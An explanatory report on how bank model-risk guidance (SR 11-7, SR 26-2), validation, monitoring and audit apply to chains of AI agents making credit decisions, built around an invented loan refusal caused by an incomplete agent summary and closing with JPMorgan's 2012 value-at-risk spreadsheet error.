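# Audit and assurance for chains of AI agents: what banking's model-risk and audit practice can certify

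## How a chain of AI agents makes a bank decision

Banks have long used statistical models for routine decisions. A credit scorecard adds up points for an applicant's income, debts and payment history; a monitoring system flags payments that resemble money laundering. A faulty model can repeat its mistake over thousands of customers before anyone notices, so banks have developed ways to check their models. People who did not build a model test it, staff trace its data back to the source, and auditors check that both have happened. Banks now also give parts of these decisions to AI agents, often several in a row. The agent that turns down a loan may then have received only another agent's summary of the applicant's bank statements. It is unsettled how far the established checks can still show that such a decision was sound.

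### One loan application

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps. A language model alone answers a prompt with text, but an agent can also call tools or act on other systems. For example, it can query a database, open a file or run a calculation, then use the result to choose its next step. In a chain of agents, each agent after the first acts on what an earlier one produced, and the chain ends in a decision or action.

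In an invented example, a cabinet-making firm with nine employees asks its bank for a five-year loan of $150,000 to buy a cutting machine. Repayments with interest would be $36,000 a year. The bank requires small firms to have a debt service coverage ratio (the cash available for repayments divided by the repayments) of at least 1.25. Three agents handle the application.

| Agent | What it receives | What it passes on |
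|---|---|---|
| Retrieval agent | Statements of the firm's two bank accounts; its last annual accounts | A one-page summary: $39,600 a year available for repayments; second account has a low balance and few movements |
| Risk agent | The summary | A profile and a rating: coverage ratio 1.10, grade 6 on a scale from 1 (best) to 8 |
| Decision agent | The profile, the rating and the bank's lending rule | Decline: too little cash flow to carry the repayments |

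The firm also rents out the upper floor of its workshop for $1,200 a month, or $14,400 a year, which goes into the second account. The tenant moved in after the last annual accounts closed, so only that account's statements show the payments. The retrieval agent opened those statements, but its description of the account, though true, leaves out the rent. With the rent included, the firm has $54,000 a year to cover $36,000, a ratio of 1.50, which is well above the threshold.

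Someone who sees only the last step will find nothing wrong. The ratio is below the threshold, the rating fits the ratio, and the stated reason follows from both. The risk agent's arithmetic is also correct. Later events are unlikely to reveal the mistake, because the firm never got the loan and the bank can't observe whether it would have repaid.

A handoff occurs when one agent passes its output to another as input, and this chain has two. The error arose upstream, in the first agent, and took effect downstream, in the third. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, describes handoffs as the source of causal dependence in a financial workflow. Later agents cannot weigh anything the summary omits unless something sends them back to the statements. Orchestration determines which agents run, in what order and with what information. Here it gives the risk agent the summary but not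 the statements. A different orchestration of the same three agents, on the same language model, could have let the risk agent open both accounts, and the firm might have received its loan. Han calls orchestration a hidden policy layer because it shapes who gets credit without appearing in the bank's lending policy.

The execution trace remains after a run as the stored record of its inputs, outputs, tool calls, handoffs, approvals and versions. If the bank keeps only the decision agent's part of the trace, the file no longer includes the rent.

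### How the chain differs from a scorecard

A scorecard fed by a database has a fixed list of fields, probably including "other income". If someone left that field empty for this firm, the gap would be visible, and a routine check could count such gaps. The retrieval agent's summary is free text, so it has no empty field to show that something was left out.

The steps also vary between runs. A scorecard returns the same score every time it is given the same stored fields. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, point out that a language model draws on chance at each step of its reasoning, so an agent with identical instructions may call different tools, in a different order, on its next run. The retrieval agent might well miss the rent on Monday and report it on Tuesday. It also chooses its tools while it runs, and it may delegate part of the work to other agents that nobody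 checked when the bank approved the first one.

This disrupts a basic control, the inventory that banks keep of their models. The inventory records each model's purpose, inputs, outputs, business line, importance, validation status and monitoring status. Staff can fill in all of this in advance for a scorecard, but for the risk agent they would have to enter "whatever the retrieval agent writes" under "inputs", and the purpose can shift when somebody edits a prompt. Narayanan and Nagaraj add that standard model-risk practice does not provide for problems caused by interactions between models that each passed their own test. The retrieval agent made no false statements, so if the bank tested it only for those, the cabinet-maker's refusal is a problem of this kind.

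The language model an agent runs on usually belongs to a provider, an outside company that hosts and updates it. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the University of Cambridge with the Bank for International Settlements, the International Monetary Fund and others, found that 63 per cent of financial firms run internal workflows on external models, and that 76 per cent use OpenAI's. A provider can change the model on its own schedule. When it does, the bank's settings stay the same, but its validation covers a version of the system that is no longer running.

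The contrast is limited because older machine-learning models also evolve as data change. Machado (2026), a member of the European Central Bank's Supervisory Board, makes this point in the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not*. He reports that banks feel well equipped because they have decades of experience validating and monitoring complex models. He accepts that this experience is an asset but argues that merely extending existing frameworks will not be enough to handle the changes AI brings. Narayanan and Nagaraj go further and want to replace the periodic inventory altogether. They support this with argument and a simulation of 17 agents, which show where the inventory could fail but not how often it has failed in a bank.

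### Who proves what in a bank

A bank that refuses a loan must explain why and be able to show how it reached the decision. Three groups inside the bank share this work, and supervisors call them the three lines of defence.

The first line is the business that owns and uses the system, in this example the small-business lending department, which deployed the three agents and answers for the refusal. The second line is risk and compliance staff outside that department. They rely mainly on independent validation, in which competent people who did not build the model test it and can get it changed. Internal audit, the third line, examines the process: whether the validators looked at the whole chain or only at the rating, and whether anyone fixed the faults they found. The bank's management body sits above all three lines and has ultimate responsibility. Machado, who told his audience that "AI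 does not dilute responsibility," expects the second line to assess important uses of AI before they start, and internal auditors to be able to review a model's behaviour independently.

In practice, Machado's supervisors keep finding ownership split between IT, data scientists, business lines and control functions, without clear responsibilities. The same could happen in the cabinet-maker's case. The IT department built the orchestration, the lending department set the threshold and the provider updates the model, so each could truthfully point to another's part in the decision. In the edition of KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) on large US banks, 83 per cent of respondents placed accountability for AI-informed decisions with the chief executive, the executive committee or a named top executive, and 12 per cent with the head of the business unit. On the wider question of who should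 bear primary responsibility, Garvey and colleagues found that 38 per cent of regulators would choose the regulated institution, compared with 18 per cent of firms. The firms' most common preference, at 35 per cent, was to decide case by case.

External auditors and supervisors also check the bank. The auditor of the annual accounts assesses whether the loans on the bank's books are worth what the bank claims. This audit does not cover refused loans, which never appear on the books. Other auditors report on the controls of outside companies that serve the bank. Supervisors, which are public authorities such as the European Central Bank or the Federal Reserve, can inspect any of this and demand changes.

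### Four meanings of "certify"

A claim that a bank has had a chain of AI agents "certified" can mean four things, some much more useful to an outsider than others.

Certification often means internal approval for use. After the second line assesses the system, a committee or an executive permits it to run for a stated purpose. This approval binds the bank's own staff, but the applicant and other banks cannot rely on it.

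An auditor's opinion is a signed conclusion that others can rely on. To reach it, an independent accountant gathers evidence and compares a subject, such as a set of accounts or a provider's controls, with written criteria. The general term for such a conclusion by an independent party is assurance. It covers only what the criteria cover and applies to a stated date or period.

Certification in the strict sense measures an organisation or product against a published standard. For AI the obvious candidate is ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage their AI systems. An outside body inspects the organisation and issues a certificate, normally for three years with yearly checks. In the survey by Garvey and colleagues, 27 per cent referred to this family of international AI standards, compared with 42 per cent for the EU's AI Act. Such a certificate concerns responsibilities,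 risk assessments and procedures, so a bank could hold one even when its chain dropped the rent.

A supervisor's examination produces findings and demands but does not give formal approval. Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that the three main US bank regulators have been asking banks what limits they place on agents, who monitors and approves the agents' actions, whether the banks can track and audit the agents' decisions, and how they would shut the agents down. The inquiries centre on areas such as cybersecurity. In October 2026 the regulators were still gathering information and had not begun to prescribe what banks should do.

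### What banks delegate to agents in 2026

Machado reports that more than 85 per cent of large banks under European supervision use AI in some form, but agents are a smaller and newer part of that use. Garvey and colleagues found that 29 per cent of financial firms were piloting agentic AI and 23 per cent were at a more mature stage, for a total of 52 per cent. The total for traditional institutions was 45 per cent. Among the large US banks in KPMG's survey, 51 per cent were piloting agents and 39 per cent were scaling them or coordinating several across workflows. KPMG does not state how many banks answered.

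Banks' disclosure of results has lagged behind their adoption of AI agents. In its quarterly count, *AI Use Case Trends in Banking* (2026), the research firm Evident classed nearly one in three of the use cases reported in the first quarter as agentic, up from 15 per cent a quarter earlier. In the second quarter, it found that only 27 per cent of new AI use cases came with a disclosed outcome, down from 41 per cent.

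These counts don't measure how much authority the agents hold. Han distinguishes four levels. In lending, an agent can assist by retrieving credit data, recommend terms, issue terms that a person has approved, or decide by itself whether to approve a loan and at what price. The cabinet-maker's chain works at the fourth level. The same model may be used at every level, but the bank needs more evidence at each higher one.

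An agent in live use at Starling Bank in Britain comes close to that level for money-laundering alerts. The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026) reports that the agent takes an alert from the monitoring system, investigates, writes the audit trail and issues a decision within 17 seconds. Starling has not disclosed how much people review these decisions, how often the agent raises false alarms, or whether it runs on another company's language model.

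Other banks let agents recommend but not decide. The technology supplier FIS sells US banks an agent built on Anthropic's Claude models, and Amalgamated Bank is now installing it. According to The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026), no case closes until an analyst confirms it, and each statement in the agent's output links to its source record. Such links would let a loan officer check every line of the cabinet-maker's summary, but they would not reveal that the rent was missing. Amalgamated projects that the FIS agent will cut the time spent on first reviews by over 90 per cent. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says agents have halved its research time on fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*).

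There is less evidence on lending. Reuters' *AI cuts some Deutsche Bank corporate loan decisions to minutes* describes a project that went live in the summer of 2026 and has shortened some decisions on smaller companies from weeks to minutes. The German version of the same interview, *Deutsche Bank macht sich fit für die "KI-Ökonomie"* (Sims and Ersen, 2026), is more cautious, presenting faster decisions as a goal and the project as under way. It is unclear from either article whether an agent or a loan officer makes the final decision. ANI's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*, which covers a report by the consultancy McKinsey, describes an unnamed large bank where several agents prepare corporate credit assessments together, halving the time credit officers spend on analysis. McKinsey also found that agents' money-laundering reports were more complete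 than analysts' reports when it measured both against a set checklist.

Some of the best-known banks have so far announced more about their AI agents than they have demonstrated. PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* lists Goldman Sachs's work with Anthropic on agents for accounting and client vetting, and Citi's plan for a virtual member of its wealth-management teams.

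None of these banks has described an agent that refuses business loans on its own, so the invented chain goes somewhat beyond documented practice. But adding a human signature at the end would change less than it might seem, because a loan officer who receives the profile and the rating sees the same ratio of 1.10 that the decision agent used and has the same reason to decline.

Four questions therefore apply to any rule, audit report or experiment that is supposed to show that such a chain is sound. Did the testing cover one agent, the handoffs, or the whole chain? Who did the testing, and could they get the system changed? Did they check against the bank statements, or only against what the agents had written about them? How long does the result hold, given that the provider may replace the model next month?

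## US model-risk guidance and independent validation

For fifteen years, US banks took their answers to most of these questions from one 21-page document, the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of its cover letter. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with the Federal Reserve's 12-page *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2 and numbered Bulletin 2026-13 by the OCC. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, so the guidance no longer covers the cabinet-maker's chain. Banks and examiners still borrow the guidance's principles for AI, and the older text describes testing in enough detail to try it on the chain.

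### What changed in April 2026

In both texts, the agencies say model risk arises because a model may be wrong or because people may use a sound model for the wrong purpose. The texts differ mainly in which banks the agencies address and how much they ask of them.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates; the inputs may be qualitative | A "complex" method of this kind; simple arithmetic is out, and so is fixed-rule software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it |
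| Which banks | No size limit from the Federal Reserve or OCC; from 2017 the FDIC applied it mainly above $1 billion in assets | Mainly banks above $30 billion in assets, and smaller ones with many or complex models |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Outside suppliers' models | The supplier provides development evidence and test results; the bank has a contingency plan | The bank gains an understanding of the model and monitors its results; no explicit contingency plan |
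| Force | Guidance, but with references to "supervisory expectations" | Non-compliance alone brings no supervisory criticism |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Out of scope |

Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, says the narrower definition appears intended to reduce the number of systems that need full treatment. The agencies limit their promise about supervisory criticism in a footnote, where they keep the right to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

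Footnote 3 excludes generative and agentic AI models because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies still expect a bank to work out suitable controls for these models through its general risk management and governance. Other machine-learning models stay in scope. In a May 2026 speech for the Federal Reserve, *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*, Bowman said supervisors had gradually applied the old guidance beyond its original purpose. She left open which parts of model risk management should apply to AI.

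The agencies planned to put that question to the industry. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC announced that the three agencies would publish "in the near future" a request for information, a formal call for comments, on model risk and banks' use of AI. There was no sign of it by early December 2026. The FDIC did publish a request for information in late November, but it concerns examinations of banks' IT and mentions agentic AI only as one of several new technologies, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. The OCC has also given its examiners a framework for generative and agentic systems, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which creates no new requirements for banks.

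CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report from June 2026, cites people familiar with the examinations as saying that supervisors rely on existing frameworks, including model risk management, when they assess AI in areas such as lending. A bank that runs the cabinet-maker's chain may therefore have to answer examiners' questions based on guidance that formally excludes it.

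### Whether the chain counts as a model

Even without footnote 3, a bank could argue that much of the chain is out of scope by assessing each agent separately. The retrieval agent writes prose, and a model's output has to be quantitative. The risk agent divides $39,600 by $36,000, which is simple arithmetic, though its grade of 6 is an estimate. The decision agent applies a fixed rule. Banks have used this kind of reasoning before. Risk.net's *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* (2026) reports that under SR 11-7 most banks classed Microsoft's Copilot and similar assistants as productivity tools, which exempted the tools from validation.

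The older definition fits the whole chain much better. In 2011 the agencies divided a model into an input component that delivers data and assumptions, a processing component that turns them into estimates, and a reporting component that turns the estimates into something the business can use. The retrieval agent fits the input component, the risk agent fits the processing component, and the decision agent uses the result. The agencies wanted validation to cover every component, including the input. On that reading, the bank could not test the rating without also testing the summary.

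If the risk agent sent its figures to the bank's ordinary credit scorecard, SR 26-2 would apply to the scorecard but not to the agents around it. Under the new guidance, a model's risk depends partly on the quality of its inputs, so the scorecard's validators would have good grounds to ask who wrote the summary and what it left out.

How thoroughly a bank should test a model depends on the model's materiality, which SR 26-2 bases on exposure (how much the bank's decisions depend on the output) and purpose (what the model is for). If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may need to do little more than identify the model and monitor its performance. A chain of agents that handles every small-business loan application creates significant exposure for a bank with $30 billion in assets, even though a single $150,000 loan is small for that bank.

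The requirement works for the chain if the bank measures exposure sensibly. The agencies give portfolio size as an example of a measure, but it would mislead here because a chain that refuses too many sound firms shrinks the loan portfolio, and so seems less important the more of these mistakes it makes. The number of applications, or the total that firms ask to borrow, would be a better measure. The agencies also now define model risk by its adverse financial consequences, whereas their 2011 definition covered adverse consequences in general, such as damage to the bank's reputation. A wrongly refused loan costs the bank some interest, but the applicant loses more, and neither text puts a figure on the applicant's loss.

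### Effective challenge

Testing achieves little if the testers can't get faults corrected, so the agencies ask for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get the model changed. SR 26-2 sets three conditions: the expertise to judge the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to have faults corrected. The 2011 text lists much the same conditions as competence, incentives and influence, and gives more detail on how to meet them. For example, validators should have no stake in whether the model passes, and a bank can tie their pay to the quality of their reviews.

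Validators of the loan chain need expertise in lending. A specialist in language models might approve the retrieval agent's summary because everything in it is true, but someone who has read many small firms' statements is more likely to ask what the second account is for.

The bank can arrange independence as it does for other models, by choosing validators from outside the lending and IT departments. It should not rely on the lending department to report problems. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC noted that users rarely challenge a result that favours them, and challenge only weakly when a model has little effect on their own results. Lending staff hear about loans that go bad, but seldom learn that a cabinet-maker who was refused a loan would have paid on time.

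Validators have authority only within the bank. They can insist that the risk agent get access to the statements or that somebody rewrite a prompt, and they can have the chain switched off if necessary, but they have no such power over the provider that hosts the language model. Effective challenge still works for everything the bank built itself, including the handoff that lost the rent. The 2011 text suggests that an auditor can check for effective challenge by looking for cases in which validators had a model changed. If a bank's orchestration has never changed after a validation, either the first design was excellent or the validators have little influence.

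### Validation before first use and conceptual soundness

Validation normally comes before a model's first use. When a business need is too urgent for that, SR 26-2 allows earlier use if the bank explains the model's limits to those concerned and adds controls such as a cap on its use. Under SR 11-7, a bank that found serious deficiencies in a model was not to use it, except under very tight constraints, until it had resolved them. The bank can validate the loan chain before launch by running it on the original statements from several hundred past applications and comparing the results with those of experienced loan officers.

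Conceptual soundness is the part of validation that examines a model's design. For a scorecard, validators ask why the developers chose these variables and this method, whether the data resemble the bank's customers, and whether published research supports the approach. They cannot do this for a language model whose provider does not disclose its training data and code. The agencies now accept that reviewing a model's theory is not always practical, and they name interpretability measures and comparisons with other models as alternatives.

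But the bank can see its own orchestration, its prompts, the tools it gave each agent and the lending rule. A validator who reads the design and finds that the risk agent never receives the statements can object before anyone runs an application. So this part of validation works for the arrangement around the language model, where the cabinet-maker's trouble began, but not for the model itself.

Where a supplier withholds the details, the 2011 text points banks to sensitivity analysis, which means changing an input slightly and checking that the output moves as it should. This method suits the chain well. The cabinet-maker needs $45,000 a year to reach a ratio of 1.25, which is $5,400 more than the summary shows. A validator can take a similar file, add the missing $5,400 as deposits of $450 a month to the second account, and check that the decision changes from decline to approve.

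One such trial would be enough for a scorecard, but an agent may take different steps on its next run. Suppose the retrieval agent overlooks deposits of this kind in one run out of five. A single trial would then miss the fault 80 per cent of the time, and ten independent trials would all miss it about 11 per cent of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). Validators therefore need to repeat each test and state an acceptable failure rate in advance, which neither text explicitly asks for.

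### Outcomes analysis and monitoring

Outcomes analysis compares what a model predicted with what happened. It is the strongest test of a scorecard, because a record of which borrowers repaid and which defaulted is better evidence than any argument about design. The loan chain has much less to compare. The cabinet-maker asked for a five-year loan, so the full result of an approval won't be known for five years, and by then the provider will probably have replaced the language model.

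In 2011 the agencies anticipated that some models' results would take a long time to arrive. For models with long horizons, they recommended supplementing the full comparison with "early warning" measures that start very shortly after launch. For example, a bank could track missed payments on approved loans in the first six months.

Waiting for loan outcomes doesn't show whether the chain was right to refuse an applicant. Suppose the chain handles 1,000 applications in a year, approves 600 and wrongly refuses 40 of the other 400. Five years later the bank knows how the 600 loans turned out, but it has no loan outcomes for those 40 firms. Scorecards have the same problem, but with them the bank at least has refused applicants' data in fixed fields and can rescore them later. To learn about the chain's refusals from outcomes, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of the firms the chain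 had turned down and accept the losses.

A quicker test is to check the summary's cash flow figure against the bank statements, which the bank can do in an afternoon. A loan officer who has not seen the summary works out the figure from both accounts, and a validator compares the two results. In the terms of SR 11-7 this is benchmarking, a comparison with an estimate from another source. If the bank samples refusals as well as approvals, it will catch cases like the cabinet-maker's. The bank still needs loan outcomes to judge whether a ratio of 1.25 is a good predictor of repayment.

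The third part of validation is ongoing monitoring, which checks that a model continues to perform as customers, products and markets change. The 2011 text is again more demanding. It includes "process verification", a check that data inputs remain accurate and complete, and the summary was incomplete. It also calls for banks to study overrides, the cases in which staff reverse a model's result, because frequent overrides suggest a faulty model. A chain that decides without staff involvement has no overrides to study. If a loan officer signs off each decision but sees only the profile and rating, a low override rate is not evidence that the chain's decisions are right.

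Sharma (2026), in *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI*, doubts that periodic checks are enough. Sharma, who leads model-risk work at Citigroup, argues that the standard tests assume a model stays the same between reviews, whereas an adaptive system can change its behaviour without being formally redeveloped. He wants more continuous monitoring and limits on use alongside the periodic review. For the loan chain, a bank could track the refusal rate, the average coverage ratio and the number of accounts mentioned in each summary. A sudden shift in any of them would deserve an investigation. But these measures won't reveal a fault present from the first day, because the faulty results would form the baseline. So the bank also has to keep checking summaries against statements after launch, far more often than once a year.

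### Outside models and unplanned uses

SR 11-7 called for suppliers to provide evidence of how they had developed a product, test results and a clear statement of its limits. Banks were then expected to validate their own use of the product. The bank's duty to validate its own use transfers best to AI agents. A bank can learn little from a provider's general test results about whether the language model can identify rent in a joiner's second account, but it can test that itself.

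The bank also needs a plan for losing its model provider. Sullivan & Cromwell note that SR 26-2 no longer explicitly requires contingency plans for suppliers' models, and they advise banks that depend heavily on suppliers to consider the change carefully. Switching language models could alter all three agents in the loan chain at once. Naming a substitute in the plan is of little use unless the bank has already run its validation tests on the chain with that substitute in place.

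The separate US guidance on outside suppliers is also changing. The agencies proposed a replacement in September 2026 and extended the comment period in November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports that the draft would let banks accept some remaining risk where they cannot practicably reduce it or have few alternatives. Both conditions apply to a bank that depends on one of a handful of language-model providers.

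Under SR 26-2, a bank that extends a model to a new use should consider further analysis of that use and review its controls. These steps depend on someone at the bank deciding on the extension, but an agent can make one in the middle of a run. If three months of statements were missing, the retrieval agent might estimate the missing income from the other nine and put the result in the summary. It would then be forecasting, which nobody had tested it to do, and the risk agent would receive the estimate as if it were a fact.

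A written statement of purpose cannot prevent this, so the requirement in its present form fails here. The bank can instead translate the purpose into technical limits by restricting the retrieval agent to certain tools and files, requiring a source record for each figure in the summary, and stopping the run if a figure has none. These limits would catch the invented income. They would not catch the missing rent, because the agent stayed within its purpose when it left the rent out.

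### One inventory entry or several

An inventory can list the loan chain as one model or as three, and the guidance doesn't settle which. In both versions, however, the agencies ask banks to assess model risk in aggregate as well as model by model. They attribute aggregate risk to interactions and dependencies among models and to shared assumptions, data or methods. In the 2011 version, they also say that developers should test how a model's results affect other models that use them as inputs.

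That addition partly answers a common criticism. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, contrasts the single models and named owners of SR 11-7 with networks of agents in which one output becomes the next input. The contrast fairly describes how banks usually organise the work, but the 2011 text did provide for models that feed other models. A bank that followed it closely would have tested what happens to the rating when the summary is incomplete.

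With three separate entries, each agent gets an owner, and if the bank also uses the retrieval agent to investigate money-laundering alerts, staff can see that a fault in it affects both activities. But all three entries could be marked "validated" when nobody had examined the handoffs. A single entry for the chain avoids that problem, but it may hide that other chains share the same parts.

Under SR 11-7, a bank could record both the loan chain and its agents in its model inventory. The guidance suggests that an entry list a model's underlying components, "which may include other models", and that variants needing their own validation have separate, cross-referenced entries. The chain would then have a main entry, which is the one that validators must test and approve, and a linked entry for each agent. Unlike a scorecard's entry, the main entry would need to record what information passes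 at each handoff, which version of the orchestration is in use, and which language model each agent runs on. If an agent can call others during a run, the bank could list only those that the agent is permitted to call.

The entry for the language model matters most for aggregate risk. According to Mondaq's *Validating Models Under SR 26-2*, the passage covers overlapping dependencies on suppliers, and the example given is of ordinary models for credit losses, stress tests and liquidity. All three agents in the loan chain run on the same language model, and the bank's other chains may too, so one weakness can appear in many places at once. Sharma adds that if many banks rely on a few providers, the banks' errors may coincide, and one bank's own controls do little about that.

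### The dispute after April 2026

The exclusion of agentic AI reopened an argument about whether validation can work for such systems. Before the change, Sharma had argued that independent validation and effective challenge remain sound principles for agents, and that supervisors should refine SR 11-7 rather than abandon it, which would leave a vacuum. He went further in a paper in the *Journal of Operational Risk*, summarised by Risk.net, arguing that banks should formally classify a generative AI system, and each application built on it, as a model and validate it before deployment. At least two large banks, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, validated such systems by default before the agencies withdrew SR 11-7.

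Others think the principles still apply through general supervision despite the exclusion. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* maintains that banks still have to face the risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need. Risk.net expects supervisors to wait for practice at the large banks to mature and then turn it into guidance, which is how SR 11-7 came about. If that is right, a bank that gives up validation now may have to rebuild it in a few years.

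An unnamed head of AI at a large global bank took the opposing view, telling Risk.net, "You cannot validate a foundation model." A foundation model is a general-purpose model, such as the language model an agent runs on. It has no single purpose to test against, and its answers vary. Many bankers who share this view also see validation as a delay they can't accept while competitors adopt the technology. In their view, banks have to rely on human review and limits on use instead.

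The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Sharma agrees that foundation models are difficult to validate in the traditional sense, and that tests of generative applications cannot be as exhaustive as tests of deterministic models. He regards validation as a way to find a system's weaknesses so that other controls can cover them. The head of AI was talking about Copilot, which employees use for almost anything, whereas the loan chain has one task. Its most important intermediate result is the cash available for repayments, and the bank's own files contain the correct figure. The bank can therefore test whether the chain gets that figure right, even if it cannot validate the language model in general.

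Neither side has published much evidence. Sharma says he based his recommendation on real-time testing, but the paper omits the results for confidentiality reasons. Risk.net gives no figures on how often validation at Bank of America or Goldman Sachs found faults that other controls had missed. For now, each side's case depends on its arguments and the particular controls it would use.

Sharma names two controls to support validation, and both have weaknesses in a chain. The first is a library of approved prompts. This suits an assistant that gets similar requests from employees, but the risk agent's prompt contains a summary another agent has just written, and nobody can approve that text in advance. The second is human review, which he calls the most important control against invented output. To catch an omission such as the missing rent, the reviewer would need both sets of statements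 and time to read them, and the bank would lose much of the time the chain saves.

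## JPMorgan's 2012 value-at-risk model

Sharma kept his test results confidential, but JPMorgan Chase has published a detailed account of a model that passed independent validation and then failed. In 2012 the bank lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. While the position was growing, the bank measured its risk with a new model that produced a figure roughly half that of the old one. A management task force at the bank published its findings in January 2013. In March, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), whose title refers to the trader Bruno Iksil, known as the "London Whale".

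The new model ran through several spreadsheets, and a person filled in each one from the one before, so it was a series of handoffs like the loan chain.

### Why the Chief Investment Office wanted a new model

The Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank had not lent out, and its London traders also ran the credit derivatives. The bank limited their risk partly through value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose on most days. A one-day VaR of $100 million at 95 per cent confidence means that losses should exceed $100 million on about one trading day in twenty. VaR puts no upper limit on the loss on such a day, although the Financial Times, quoted in Naked Capitalism's *JP Morgan Loss Bomb Confirms That It’s Time to Kill VaR* (2012), described it as the "maximum possible" daily loss.

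The task force found that the traders thought the old model overstated their risk. The CIO also expected new international capital rules to require a better one. The matter became urgent in January 2012 because the traders were adding to their positions and the whole bank exceeded its VaR limit of $125 million. According to the Senate subcommittee, senior managers, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, raised the limit to $140 million until the end of the month. The new model took effect on 27 January, and the CIO's VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million.

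In May the bank went back to an older model and restated the CIO's first-quarter VaR from $67 million to $129 million, Naked Capitalism reported.

### Approval with conditions

The man who built the new model worked for the traders' side of the CIO. He had never built a VaR model before and did not get the support he asked for, according to the task force findings in CFO magazine. The bank's validators, the Model Review Group, saw that the spreadsheets depended on manual copying and pasting and noticed a few other problems. They approved the model anyway, but asked the CIO to automate it and fix another significant flaw. The group discovered only after the losses that nobody had automated anything, according to Radamisto's *The Importance of Excel* (2013), which reprints an account by the law professor James Kwak.

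The task force judged that the review had focused on the model's methodology and on test results that the CIO itself had supplied. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* cites an email urging the developer to "keep the pressure" on the validators, and the task force saw some evidence that they had sped up their review and become more willing to overlook operational flaws. After approval, the developer ran the model himself. People still entered data by hand, without enough checks, and often changed the formulas.

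### A sum in place of an average

The model estimated volatility from daily percentage changes in certain rates, including hazard rates, which express the chance of default that market prices imply. The developer meant to subtract the old rate from the new one and divide by the average of the two, a common choice because it treats a rise and an equal fall alike. The spreadsheet "divided by their sum instead of their average", in the task force's words, as quoted in R-bloggers' *Did an Excel error bring down the London Whale?* The sum is twice the average, so every percentage change came out at half its proper size.

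An invented rate over four days illustrates the effect.

| Rate moves from | to | Change divided by average (intended) | Change divided by sum (spreadsheet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00% | 1.10% | +9.5% | +4.8% |
| 1.10% | 1.04% | −5.6% | −2.8% |
| 1.04% | 1.12% | +7.4% | +3.7% |
| 1.12% | 1.05% | −6.5% | −3.2% |
| Standard deviation | | 8.4% | 4.2% |

Volatility in this example is the standard deviation of the changes, which measures how widely they scatter. Suppose a position loses $1 million for every 1 per cent rise in the rate. If daily changes follow a bell curve around zero, the 95 per cent VaR is 1.645 times the volatility, so the correct figure is $13.9 million, but the spreadsheet gives $6.9 million. Nothing in the last column looks odd by itself, because the signs are right, the larger moves are still the larger ones, and a daily change of 4.8 per cent is believable.

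The published evidence doesn't show how much of the fall from $132 million to $66 million came from the formula error and how much from the new method. The task force thought the error had probably halved the measured volatility, but could not establish how much that had lowered the VaR, because the error may not have affected every instrument and changes in correlations would have offset part of its effect. The traders had also expected the new method to produce a lower figure even without mistakes.

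### What the error did not cause

A wrong risk figure can cause a trading loss only if someone holds a position. The Senate subcommittee found that the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March 2012. By then the traders could hardly sell without moving prices against themselves.

JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (July 2012) described the CIO's judgment, execution and escalation in the first quarter as poor. The bank also had a separate fault in how it valued the positions, which correcting the spreadsheet would not have fixed. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the first-quarter losses went undetected partly because the CIO unit responsible for checking the traders' valuations was ineffective.

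The low VaR removed a warning. Under the old model, the CIO would probably have stayed over its limits in February and March, and somebody would have had to cut the position or approve another exception. But there is good reason to doubt that the warning would have changed much. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's various risk limits in the first four months of 2012, and the traders kept buying until late March. In January, management had responded to a breach by raising the limit.

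Even a correct VaR gave little indication of a loss this large. The restated $129 million is about a fiftieth of the eventual loss, because it estimates losses from one day's trading and the bank needed months to exit its positions. The news report in Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013) therefore overstates the new formula's role when it describes the loss as "fueled by" it. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) is closer to the bank's findings because it assigns the spreadsheet part of the blame.

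### Which check would have caught it

Validating a method means checking whether its mathematics suits the purpose, while validating its implementation means checking whether the spreadsheet or program in daily use carries out that mathematics. Here, dividing by the average was a sound choice, so a reviewer who read only the description of the method would have had no reason to object.

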